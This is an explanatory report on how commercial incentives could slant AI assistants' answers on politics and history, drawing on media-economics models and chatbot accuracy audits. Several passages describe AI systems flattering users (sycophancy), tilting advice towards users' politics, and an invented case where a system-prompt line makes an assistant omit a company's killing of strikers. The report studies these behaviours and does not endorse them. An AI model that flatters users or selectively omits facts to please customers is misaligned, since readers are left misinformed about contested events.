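# Commercial incentives and the distortion of political, historical and scientific information by AI systems

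## What would count as commercial distortion of information by AI?

Commercial distortion of information by AI is slant or falsehood in AI systems' answers that repeatedly serves someone's income and would shrink if that income went away. Slant is a consistent lean in what an answer says, leaves out or emphasises, whether or not each statement in it is true. The concern is mostly about AI assistants, or chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People now ask these products questions about elections and wars that they once took to a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a search engine. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

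### How an answer is produced

Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that a developer trains on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer requests. There are five points at which someone can shape what the user reads.

The first point at which an outside party could influence a model is the training text, which the developer chooses mostly from web pages, books and archives and then filters. The party could pay the developer to include its material, but it can also publish a great deal and wait for the developer's software to collect it, which requires no payment to the developer. Governments already have this second kind of influence. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that government control of the media affects what models write, through the training text.

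The next stage is preference training, which rewards the model for answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. The developer has nearly complete control over this stage because it hires the raters and writes their guidelines. A large customer or a government could press for guidelines that suit it, but money is more likely to influence the training indirectly, because users who like the answers keep their subscriptions.

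Before a model answers a user's question, it has usually read a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not normally see. The company that runs the assistant writes this prompt, but a firm that builds its own product on the same model writes its own. The system prompt is the cheapest place to intervene, since one added sentence can affect every conversation and requires no retraining. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) lists it as one route for commercial influence, along with the memory that some assistants keep of earlier conversations. A brand association in that memory could affect every later answer at no further cost to the advertiser.

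Many assistants then search for documents and base their answers on them, a step called retrieval. Website owners can pay consultants to rewrite their pages so that assistants will repeat or cite them, which is known as generative engine optimisation. An advertiser could also pay the search operator, who decides how to rank the documents. In the scheme Qiu and Mei describe, the system would score each document for relevance, add an amount that depends on the advertiser's bid, and pass the top documents to the model. The model would then write from a biased selection, and the result would read like any other answer. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctioned places inside the text of its answers.

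Last, the operator decides what to display around the answer, such as advertisements, product listings, links and suggested next questions. Advertisers pay for this openly. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that the labelled advertisements it puts below ChatGPT's answers do not influence them. An advertisement below an answer does not itself change the wording, but it gives the operator a paying customer with an interest in the wording, and the operator also controls or influences all the earlier points.

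### Where the money comes from

OpenAI names four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, advertising, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers who use its models. Together these were bringing in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to anonymous sources of the *Wall Street Journal* cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This figure is a run rate, meaning revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year.

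Advertising is a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's finance chief put the advertising run rate at $2 billion before the Cyber Monday shopping peak and $3 billion after it, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If the figures for advertising and total revenue are roughly right, advertisers supply about one dollar in twenty, and nearly all the rest comes from people and firms who pay for the product. At OpenAI, at least, the larger incentive is to keep paying customers content, although advertising gets most of the public suspicion.

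But subscribers are a minority of users. *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026) puts the unpaid share of consumer use at 97% in January 2026, which explains why companies look for advertisers. Companies trade off subscription income against advertising income when they design their plans. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that when ChatGPT's advertisements began in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

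A company or government that buys AI services under contract has more influence over the provider than an individual subscriber does. A ministry or car manufacturer that dislikes an answer can complain directly to its account manager, whereas a subscriber can cancel a plan worth a few dollars a month.

Under a content licence, an AI company usually pays a publisher for lawful use of its archive. This gives the company a reason to draw on that archive in preference to others. The publisher may also gain readers if the assistant cites it often.

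Incentives can also come from the owner's other businesses. Google sells search advertising, Microsoft sells office software, and Meta runs social networks. Such an owner might gain if its AI favoured its own products or its side in a public dispute. Ji and colleagues note that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise advertisements across its apps. Meta can therefore earn money from a conversation that contains no advertisements. Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of advertising removes one incentive, but not those from subscriptions and contracts.

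### One strike, four explanations

People often confuse four different things when they complain about biased AI, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose that workers at Calder Steel, which is still in business, went on strike for eleven weeks in 1934, and that company guards shot and killed three picketers. Today a user asks an AI assistant what happened in the strike.

Suppose an AI assistant says that five pickets died in a strike, says two when the user asks again, and gives the right number the next day. This is random error, because the mistakes go in both directions and knowing who stands to gain would not help anyone predict them.

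Now suppose that every answer dwells on the stones that pickets threw and mentions the shooting only in the last line, because the town's one newspaper took the owner's side and its back issues are online, while the union's leaflets sit in a box. This slant suits Calder Steel very well, but its cause is non-commercial. The newspaper may have had commercial reasons of its own in 1934, but the AI company's income plays no part. Calder pays nothing for the slant, and the answers would stay the same if the AI company gave up all its revenue.

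Preference training can also produce slant that nobody paid for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 study of the models that stand in for human raters, found signs that standard preference training magnifies small quirks in its data. If raters happened to prefer answers that end on a note of reconciliation, an AI system trained on their preferences would tend to end its account of the Calder strike that way too.

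Slant required by law is different again. If the strike took place in a country that bans insults to the army, and soldiers fired the shots, the assistant might leave out who fired when answering users there but name the soldiers everywhere else. Money still plays some part, since the company could withdraw from the country but prefers to stay and sell. But a charity offering the same assistant under the same law would have to make the same omission, which seems a good enough reason to class the case separately. If the company cut more than the law required, to keep officials friendly, the additional cuts would count as commercial distortion.

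The final case is commercial distortion. Calder Steel signs a large contract for the assistant, and the AI company adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to treat the histories of the company's customers "constructively". Until then, the model's answers named the guards. From that week, they describe a long dispute that ended in a wage agreement. When the contract lapses and the company removes the line, the answers name the guards again.

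The "constructive" answer gives the reader a false idea of 1934, even though every sentence in it may be true. The strike did last eleven weeks and end in a wage agreement, and the company did later build the town a clinic. But the answer omits the deaths, gives its space to the settlement, and takes its facts from the company's centenary history. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) defines "communication bias" as the systematic favouring of certain perspectives in a model's output. The definition covers answers like this one because it includes bias in the selection of facts, as well as in claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false.

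Selection of this kind shifted readers' attitudes to policy in a preregistered experiment that Qiu and Mei cite. Tohidi and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written articles that were equally accurate but differed in emphasis. Such selection is harder to detect than a false statement. Most measures of answer quality miss omissions, so a fact-check would find no errors in the Calder answer.

### What the evidence has to show

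In the invented case, the cause is known because it is part of the story. A charge of commercial distortion against a real assistant is justified only if all three conditions are met: its answers lean consistently in one direction, across enough questions and repeated runs to rule out chance; an identifiable party gains from the lean; and the answers change when the incentive changes.

Someone other than the AI company may gain from the distortion. Qiu and Mei distinguish between advertisers who pay the platform, platforms that favour their own products, and outsiders who plant or rewrite web pages without the platform's cooperation. The resulting answers can look identical, but the remedies are disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for platforms that favour their own products, and better security against outsiders.

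They also give the requirement of change an exact form. Let *x* be a product that someone wants to promote, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the context of the conversation, and π a commercial intervention, such as a payment that moves a document up the ranking. The influence of π is then

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

or the probability that the system recommends *x* with the intervention, minus the probability without it. The *do* means that the investigator switches the intervention on or off and leaves the rest alone, which is stronger than noticing that the two tend to occur together. Although Qiu and Mei have products in mind, *x* can just as well stand for a claim. If the assistant mentions the Calder guards in 90 runs out of 100 without the line in the system prompt, and in 20 out of 100 with it, the influence of that line on the mention is −0.7.

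A number like that is not enough to establish distortion. If the AI company buys a licence to a newspaper archive that contains the inquest report, and mentions of the guards go up, money has improved the answer. Someone still has to compare both versions with the historical record. The version without the intervention isn't automatically neutral, because it may already reflect the bias of the town's newspaper. The definition also doesn't require a particular motive. A company that rewards pleasing answers because they sell can distort history even if no one there has a view on the strike.

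Most published studies of bias in language models establish only its direction. *POW*, a 2025 paper on the range of political views that models will express, summarises a good deal of this work. In one typical exercise, David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them placed it on the left. Other researchers found it leaning towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. These studies measured the lean in the model's output but did not test whether it changed with anyone's income. One can always think of somebody who benefits from a lean in either direction, so the second requirement is easy to meet after the fact.

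Even the direction of a measured political lean can be less certain than it looks. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that prompt wording and further training both changed models' scores on the test, which many such studies use, though the political content of the training made no particular difference.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models from seven companies before and after post-training, the stage that follows initial training on text and includes preference training. The models were given descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The study swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel out position effects. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral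 on China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their maker's home region, with Chinese models becoming more favourable to China and Western ones less favourable.

This is suggestive, and a company operating under the Chinese government has a plausible motive. But six out of seven could be due to chance (p = 0.125 by a simple count, though a test that also used the size of the shifts gave 0.032), and of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. More importantly, the experiment removed a stage of training but did not vary Alibaba's business interests, so it cannot show whether those interests caused the shifts. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell a deliberate aim from a side effect of tuning for something else, such as helpfulness.

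The work on state media has a design closer to what would be needed to show commercial distortion. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated material in open collections of training text, ran training experiments, then audited commercial models and compared countries. The experiments matter most because they let the researchers control the suspected cause.

A counterfactual audit tests for commercial influence by comparing a system's answers with and without one suspected cause, all else held equal. AI companies could run such audits on themselves fairly easily, since they can delete a line from a system prompt or switch off a ranking bonus and ask the same thousand questions again. Outsiders can only approximate this by comparing a plan that carries advertisements with one that does not, or answers from before a contract with those from after it. Other differences can skew both comparisons,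 since the cheaper plan may run on a weaker model, and the company may have updated the model in the month it signed the contract.

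## When does slanting answers pay?

The worry that advertising would corrupt an information service is older than AI assistants. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) introduced Google. In an appendix, Brin and Page, then Stanford doctoral students, wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". As an example, they noted that one of the top results for "cellular phone" in their prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

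"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", the 1998 paper that introduced Google, describes how search engines can profit from biased results. OpenText reportedly sold the top places for particular searches, which caused an uproar, and it did not last as a search engine. The paper's greater concern was bias that the market would tolerate because hardly anyone could detect it, such as a small ranking bonus for friendly companies and a small penalty for competitors. The paper also reports that a major search engine failed to return a large airline's home page in a search for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that name, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. A search engine funded by advertising can therefore profit from poor results even if no advertiser asks for them.

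Whether slanting answers pays depends on how many users leave when the answers get worse. The economists Ellman and Germano modelled newspapers that sell news to readers and the readers' attention to advertisers. In their model, a monopoly newspaper plays down news that would hurt its advertisers' sales. Competing newspapers eventually do this less as advertising grows, because each reader becomes worth more and accurate news attracts readers. But advertisers can reverse the improvement by credibly threatening to pull their ads from any paper that prints damaging stories.

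Argentina's main newspapers gave less front-page coverage to government corruption in months when they received more money from government advertising. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, measured this coverage in the country's four main newspapers between 1998 and 2007. When a paper's monthly income from government advertising was one standard deviation higher, it ran 0.23 fewer front pages of scandal coverage that month, or 18% of a standard deviation. The relationship held after they allowed for differences between papers, months and individual scandals. It is still a correlation, and much the same pattern would appear if the government moved its advertising to papers that had already reduced their coverage.

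### Readers who like to be agreed with

The paying customers who supply most of OpenAI's revenue may want slant too. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models what newspapers would print if readers liked to see their beliefs confirmed. The newspapers in the model never print anything false and slant stories only by choosing details. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper might run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quote a gloomy economist and show a photograph of a queue for benefits, while another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

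The model puts all this on a single scale. Let *d* be what the facts show, for instance about the state of the economy, and let *b* be what the reader believes. The newspaper adds a slant *s*, so the news it reports is *n* = *d* + *s*. The reader's benefit from the paper is

$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \phi (n - b)^2 - P$$

where ū is the value of having a paper at all and *P* is its price. The weight χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, since it takes effort to work out the truth from a slanted report. The weight φ measures how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts the belief *b*.

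To find the slant this reader likes best, replace *n* with *d* + *s*, differentiate with respect to *s*, and set the result to zero:

$$-2\chi s - 2\phi (d + s - b) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^* = \frac{\phi}{\phi + \chi}\,(b - d)$$

This matches the slant that Mullainathan and Shleifer derive for a monopoly newspaper whose readers all share a belief. These readers want the news moved a fixed fraction of the way from the facts to their belief.

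For example, a reader who puts a weight of 1 on agreement and 3 on accuracy, and whose belief lies 0.8 from the facts, prefers a slant of 1/(1 + 3) of that gap, or 0.2. This reader's discomfort is 0.64 with a straight report and 0.48 with the preferred slant. It rises to 1.92 with a report that agrees completely, because that requires so much slant. So the reader will pay a little extra for mild slant but would much rather have a straight report than one that agrees completely.

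If φ is zero, the best slant is also zero, and newspapers report without slant whether or not they have competitors. For political questions put to AI assistants, φ may well be small, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in a survey described in *AI's Political Architecture*.

Competition does not remove the slant when φ is positive. If all readers share a belief, two rival newspapers both choose the slant *s*\* and compete the price down to zero, so readers get the same slant more cheaply. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that a country's readers may largely agree on foreign affairs.

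When readers are divided, competition makes slanting worse. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from 0.8 below the facts to 0.8 above them, with the same weights as before. A monopoly newspaper aims at the middle of this range, so it prints the facts without slant. Two competing newspapers slant in opposite directions, towards points 1.2 below and 1.2 above the facts, which are 50% further from the facts than the most extreme readers' beliefs. Each newspaper therefore slants by 0.3, although even the most extreme readers want only 0.2.

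The rivals do this because similar newspapers have to undercut each other on price. Mullainathan and Shleifer consider a case where both weights are 1 and beliefs run from −1 to 1. If the papers aim at the two ends, a distance of 2 apart, a paper that moves slightly towards the centre loses twice as much from lower prices as it gains from extra readers. Both therefore move outwards until they are 3 apart, where the two effects cancel out. A conscientious reader who buys both papers can still get all the facts, because each paper prints what the other leaves out.

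### A separate answer for every user

A newspaper has to print one edition for all its readers, but an AI assistant can give each user a different answer, based on the wording of the question or its memory of earlier conversations. Mullainathan and Shleifer discuss a similar case in a footnote, where they observe that a single owner of two newspapers would fit each one to its readers' tastes but would have no reason to slant either one beyond the views of the most extreme readers.

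The formula can be extended to one edition per person. With the same weights, a user whose belief lies 0.8 above the facts gets a slant of 0.2, one whose belief lies 0.4 below them gets −0.1, and one whose belief matches them gets an answer with no slant. Rival providers no longer gain from moving apart, since either can offer each user exactly the slant that user prefers. Measured by average squared slant, a personalised assistant (about 0.013) does better than the two rival newspapers (0.09) but worse than the single newspaper that aimed at the middle (zero).

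Personalisation removes the benefit of reading both sides. If a user puts the same question to a second assistant that has inferred the same belief, both answers will omit the same unwelcome facts. In the model, a reader who compares two newspapers slanted the same way is left with the smaller of the two slants. Users also have no easy way to learn what others are told. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) make this point about languages in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. When a company serves English, Spanish and French speakers through one product, customers who never see how the answers differ between languages cannot complain or leave because of it.

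Assistants could still drift apart politically even if no company chooses this. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) explores this possibility with an agent-based model, a simulation of many individual users. If people choose assistants along political lines and companies train on their feedback, the models may move further towards the views of their existing users.

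### Agreement as a sign of quality

Slanting answers can pay even when users want only the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) starts from the fact that readers cannot directly observe a source's quality. Readers judge it partly by whether the source's reports sound plausible, and a report sounds more plausible when it fits what they already believe.

Suppose a user is 80% sure that a blockade caused a certain famine. The user also thinks the assistant is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a guesser that is right half the time. If the assistant blames the blockade, the user should now think it 62% likely to be the expert. If it says the blockade was not the cause, the user should think it only 29% likely. So an expert assistant that knows the blockade was not to blame damages its reputation by saying so.

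The incentive reverses if the user later learns that the unwelcome answer was correct, because the probability that the assistant is the expert then rises to 67%. The theory therefore predicts little slant about who won yesterday's election and more about the causes of a war, a question that will never be conclusively settled. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant, whereas in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model competition increases slant when the audience is divided.

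*What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), a later study by the same two economists, tested whether readers or owners have more influence on slant. It compared the language of American daily newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant. Ownership explained "virtually none" of it, according to The Economist's *A Biased Market*, which described an earlier version of the study.

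This is good evidence that customers can matter more than owners, but it may not apply to AI. Each of those newspapers had its own local readership, and an owner who imposed one political line on a whole chain would have lost readers in half the towns. A large AI company serves very different audiences with a few models, and can change all their answers through the system prompt. Its owner's preferences could therefore have more effect, at least on questions where few users would notice the slant.

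### Staff and outside payers

Slant can also come from the people who produce the information. In *Persistent Media Bias* (2006), David Baron assumes that journalists advance their careers with striking stories and therefore want the freedom to exaggerate. A publisher that seeks only profit may tolerate this, because journalists will accept lower pay in return. Readers learn to distrust slanted news, so it sells for less, but the publisher can save more on wages than it loses in revenue. At an AI company, the closest equivalents to journalists would be the employees who write rating guidelines and system prompts.

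Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, consider a government that pays the media to suppress bad news. If every other outlet stays silent, an outlet that reports a scandal gets the whole audience for the story. The government therefore has to pay each outlet what it would earn as the only one with the story. If that audience is worth $10 million, silencing one outlet costs $10 million and silencing five costs $50 million. The payment may be a licence or favourable regulation instead of cash.

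The number of independent outlets matters a great deal and is easy to overestimate in AI. Ten assistants built on the same language model are closer to one outlet than to ten, because whoever influences that model influences all of them. The same goes for assistants that share a search index.

### Theories written for AI

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that has better information than the user about a fact relevant to a decision. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels, which creates an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable political tilt, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake some of it for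 information, and their factual beliefs shift towards what suits their politics.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) are more optimistic about users who see through flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* sketches a model of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In the model, users who expect a certain amount of sycophancy discount the advice accordingly, so the amount does not affect how far apart their choices end up. Sycophancy does harm when users are naive about it or when it exceeds what they are used to. More flattery does not necessarily sell better either, since participants in the paper's experiment found an extra-sycophantic assistant less useful.

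Egorov and Sonin also separate what users want to be true from what they expect to be true, which Mullainathan and Shleifer combine in a single belief, *b*. They find that distortion matters most when users' wants and expectations differ. For example, a user might support a tariff but correctly suspect that it raised prices. Advice slanted to suit her politics could talk her out of that suspicion. If she already thought the tariff was harmless, the same advice would change her beliefs less. This differs from the usual fear about echo chambers, which is that people whose politics and beliefs already agree are most at risk.

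The distinction also suggests a test in which researchers vary the user's stated preference and stated belief independently, then infer from the answers how strongly the AI responds to the facts. This test would be useful for political and historical questions because researchers would not need to change the facts.

Ji and colleagues return to advertising, with a model of a single AI company that offers several plans. For each plan it chooses the quality of the answers, *q*, the amount of advertising, α, from 0 to 1, and the price. Advertising reduces the quality that the user actually gets to

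$$q(1 - \delta\alpha)$$

where δ is the share of quality lost under full advertising. The loss covers recommendations steered towards sponsors, but also users' distrust and their reluctance to share personal details. The model therefore assumes that advertising makes answers less useful and works out who bears the cost.

In one of their numerical examples, δ is 0.6. With users ranked by how much they value quality, the formulas give the top 15% a plan without advertising, the next 18% a plan with some, and the next 42% a plan with full advertising. The bottom 25% get no useful service. With subscriptions alone, the bottom half would get no useful service, so advertising brings in people who would otherwise be left out. But any slant that comes with it falls mainly on those who pay least. People on the plan without advertising also lose, because the cheaper plans in the middle have become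 worse alternatives and the company can charge more for the same service.

Limiting advertising can benefit consumers more than banning it. In another example, with δ at 0.9, total consumer benefit is 0.049 when the company may use at most 78% of the maximum amount of advertising, 0.042 under a ban, and 0.032 with no limit. The limit reduces the damage to the answers while leaving enough income to pay for good ones. These figures depend on the chosen values, and the model leaves out rival companies.

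Rivalry is the subject of Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask whether a user can get good advice from several AI providers when none of them shares her interests. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be her benefit from taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the benefit to provider *i*. The key assumption is that, for every action and state,

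$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where the weights *w*ᵢ are not negative, *c* is a constant and ε is a small error. In other words, some weighted combination of the providers' interests comes close to the user's own.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goal includes the patient's recovery, but also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, averaging the systems' goals cancels out these biases and leaves the doctor's own goal. They prove that competition then serves her about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would. One version of the result assumes that she consults all the systems and that a perfectly aligned one could lead her to the best decision. In another, she tests them all and then uses only the best one.

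The assumption is easier to satisfy when providers are more varied. In a test on opinion polls, Collina and colleagues found that a combination of language models' answers matched people's views better than any single model did. But the assumption fails if all the providers share a bias. If every sponsor would rather sell a drug than see the doctor recommend exercise, averaging does not remove that preference. The same would happen in politics if every large AI company wanted to stay on good terms with the same government.

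The user also has to be able to judge the providers. A doctor eventually sees whether her patients recover, but someone who asks about the causes of a famine may never find out which assistant was right. The theorem also guarantees only that users get what they value. If part of what they value is agreement, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition will lead providers to slant their answers to suit them.

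This largely explains why the theories disagree about competition. Rivals have a reason to be accurate if users want accuracy and can recognise it, but a reason to slant answers if users reward agreement or mistake it for competence. The table gives the conditions for each theory.

| Theory | More slant when | Less slant when |
|---|---|---|
| Ellman and Germano on advertisers | One provider dominates, or advertisers can credibly threaten to leave | Rivals compete for users whose attention is valuable |
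| Mullainathan and Shleifer on taste for agreement | Beliefs lie far from the facts, or rivals with one version each split a divided audience | Users dislike slant much more than contradiction |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro on reputation | Users hold firm beliefs and never learn the truth | The truth comes out soon, or rivals expose errors |
| Baron on staff | Staff accept lower pay for freedom to slant | Lost sales exceed the saving on wages |
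| Besley and Prat on capture | There are few independent providers | There are many, and each must be paid separately |
| Egorov and Sonin on political advice | Users know little about the subject | Users are well informed |
| Ji and colleagues on plans, if advertising slants answers | Each advertisement earns more | Users value quality enough to pay for it, or computing gets cheaper |
| Collina and colleagues on rival providers | Providers share a bias, or users cannot compare them | Biases offset each other and users can tell good advice from bad |

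## How accurate and how slanted are AI accounts of politics and history?

Two tests from the first half of 2026 give very different impressions of how accurate AI assistants are about current affairs. *Introducing NewsBench* describes one of them, an audit published in May by the startup Forum AI. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and everyday matters to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. The error rate was nearly 36% for questions about elections and nearly 52% for Grok's election answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

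Chatbots look very accurate in the other test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on news that the BBC had published the same day in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The test used 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0%, and two more models scored above 90%.

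Much of the gap comes from what counts as a failure. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one fact at a time, whereas Forum AI marked a whole answer as inaccurate if any detail in it was wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of individual facts right, a typical answer contains nine facts, and the errors are independent. The chance that an answer contains at least one error is then

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

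which is close to the figure for election answers. The two results could almost describe the same assistant.

Multiple choice also makes a question easier. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the five options, and accuracy fell from 86.9% with them to about 71% without them. Their test was also easier because search software can easily find BBC stories and every question was clearly worded. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored between 88% and 96% dropped to between 19% and 70%. In 64% of cases, the most vulnerable model answered as if the false detail were true.

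The marking in the May audit is also open to some doubt, because AI judges did it. Forum AI adjusted these judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. They therefore disagreed with the experts more often (14%) than they found an error in ChatGPT's answers (9%).

The two studies rank the companies in nearly opposite order. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.0% on the BBC questions, behind every model from the other companies, but ChatGPT was easily the most accurate assistant in the May audit. Grok went from second of six to last of four. New versions of the models and differences in access to the BBC's website may each explain part of this. Grok cited BBC articles for 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 for 0.2% and Claude for none. The BBC restricts automated collection of its pages, and Suzgun and colleagues suggest that companies that respect the restrictions cite it less. Neither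 ranking is strong evidence of which company cares most about accuracy.

### Other tests of accuracy

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. That figure includes more than factual errors. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), for instance a link that did not support the claim, and 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Gemini raised the average considerably, with sourcing problems in 72% of its answers.

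The prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The journalists were assessing products that compete with their employers for an audience, which could have affected their ratings on criteria that call for judgement, such as whether an answer gives enough context.

Assistants did worse where the facts were still changing or the question called for interpretation, which is true of many political questions. Leaving out sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants were improving, though. Among answers that BBC journalists marked, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

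Later tests of election questions show further improvement in accuracy, but some answers were incomplete. The American nonprofit States United asked basic voter questions in autumn 2025 and found errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search and 8.2% of ChatGPT's (*AI and Elections*, 2026). In early 2026 it found none. But when it asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time, so a voter could miss a candidate even if the answer contained no false statements.

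In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked harder questions that June, choosing ten American states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%, but the researchers asked each question only once and had to test Meta's assistant by a different method. Across all six models, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish.

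The same study included leading questions built on false or misleading claims about elections, such as claims of widespread voting by noncitizens. No model endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had a similar result with falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that the assistants mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are consistent with the poor scores on false details in BBC questions, because an assistant can find a rebuttal of claims about noncitizen voting, which fact-checkers have written a great deal about, but not of a detail that a researcher has just made up.

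### What users come to believe

An error rate does not measure whether people end up better or worse informed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They first surveyed 2,499 people after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used an AI assistant for information relevant to their vote.

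They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used an AI assistant and the rest a search engine. Everyone rated how far they agreed with a set of true and false statements before and after the research.

Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by about the same amount. In the statistical model, research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26, and using AI instead of search changed this by 0.02 (uncertainty interval −0.09 to 0.13). Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range, so the trial found no difference but cannot rule out a small one. In further trials, instructing GPT-4o to flatter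 or persuade participants made no detectable difference to what they learned.

The result is compatible with high error rates, because search engines also return bad pages and someone can learn the main facts about immigration from an answer that gets a date wrong. But the trial covered four long-running topics with plenty of good material online, so it is weaker evidence about breaking news, where assistants make more mistakes.

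### Which way the answers lean

The largest study of how users perceive slant is a 2025 survey by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare 24 models' answers to political questions, and collected 180,126 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers were more ambivalent, and respondents saw them as less slanted. Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

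The survey in *AI's Political Architecture* suggested that supporters of both parties prefer neutral answers, which makes it hard to explain the left lean as an attempt to please customers. A company that wanted only to sell subscriptions would presumably remove the lean. However, the survey measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer can look slanted when the facts favour one side.

AI assistants' answers still leaned politically in 2026, but the direction depended on the company. Almost a quarter of the answers in the May audit failed Forum AI's test of neutrality. ChatGPT's failed answers leaned left about 16 times as often as right. The ratio was 13 to 1 for Claude and 5 to 1 for Gemini. Grok's failed answers leaned right 4 times as often as left. xAI's changes to Grok are one of the clearer cases of an owner's influence. These ratios describe only the failed answers, so they do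 not mean that most of any assistant's answers are slanted. Anthropic told Bloomberg, whose report The Star carried, that it trains Claude to be even-handed and would like to see the underlying data.

A single number for slant can be misleading, as one pair of prompts shows. Forum AI gave each assistant the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and, separately, the statement that they threaten it. Grok took the conservative side both times. ChatGPT agreed with both statements, so it failed to be neutral but didn't lean in either direction. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either.

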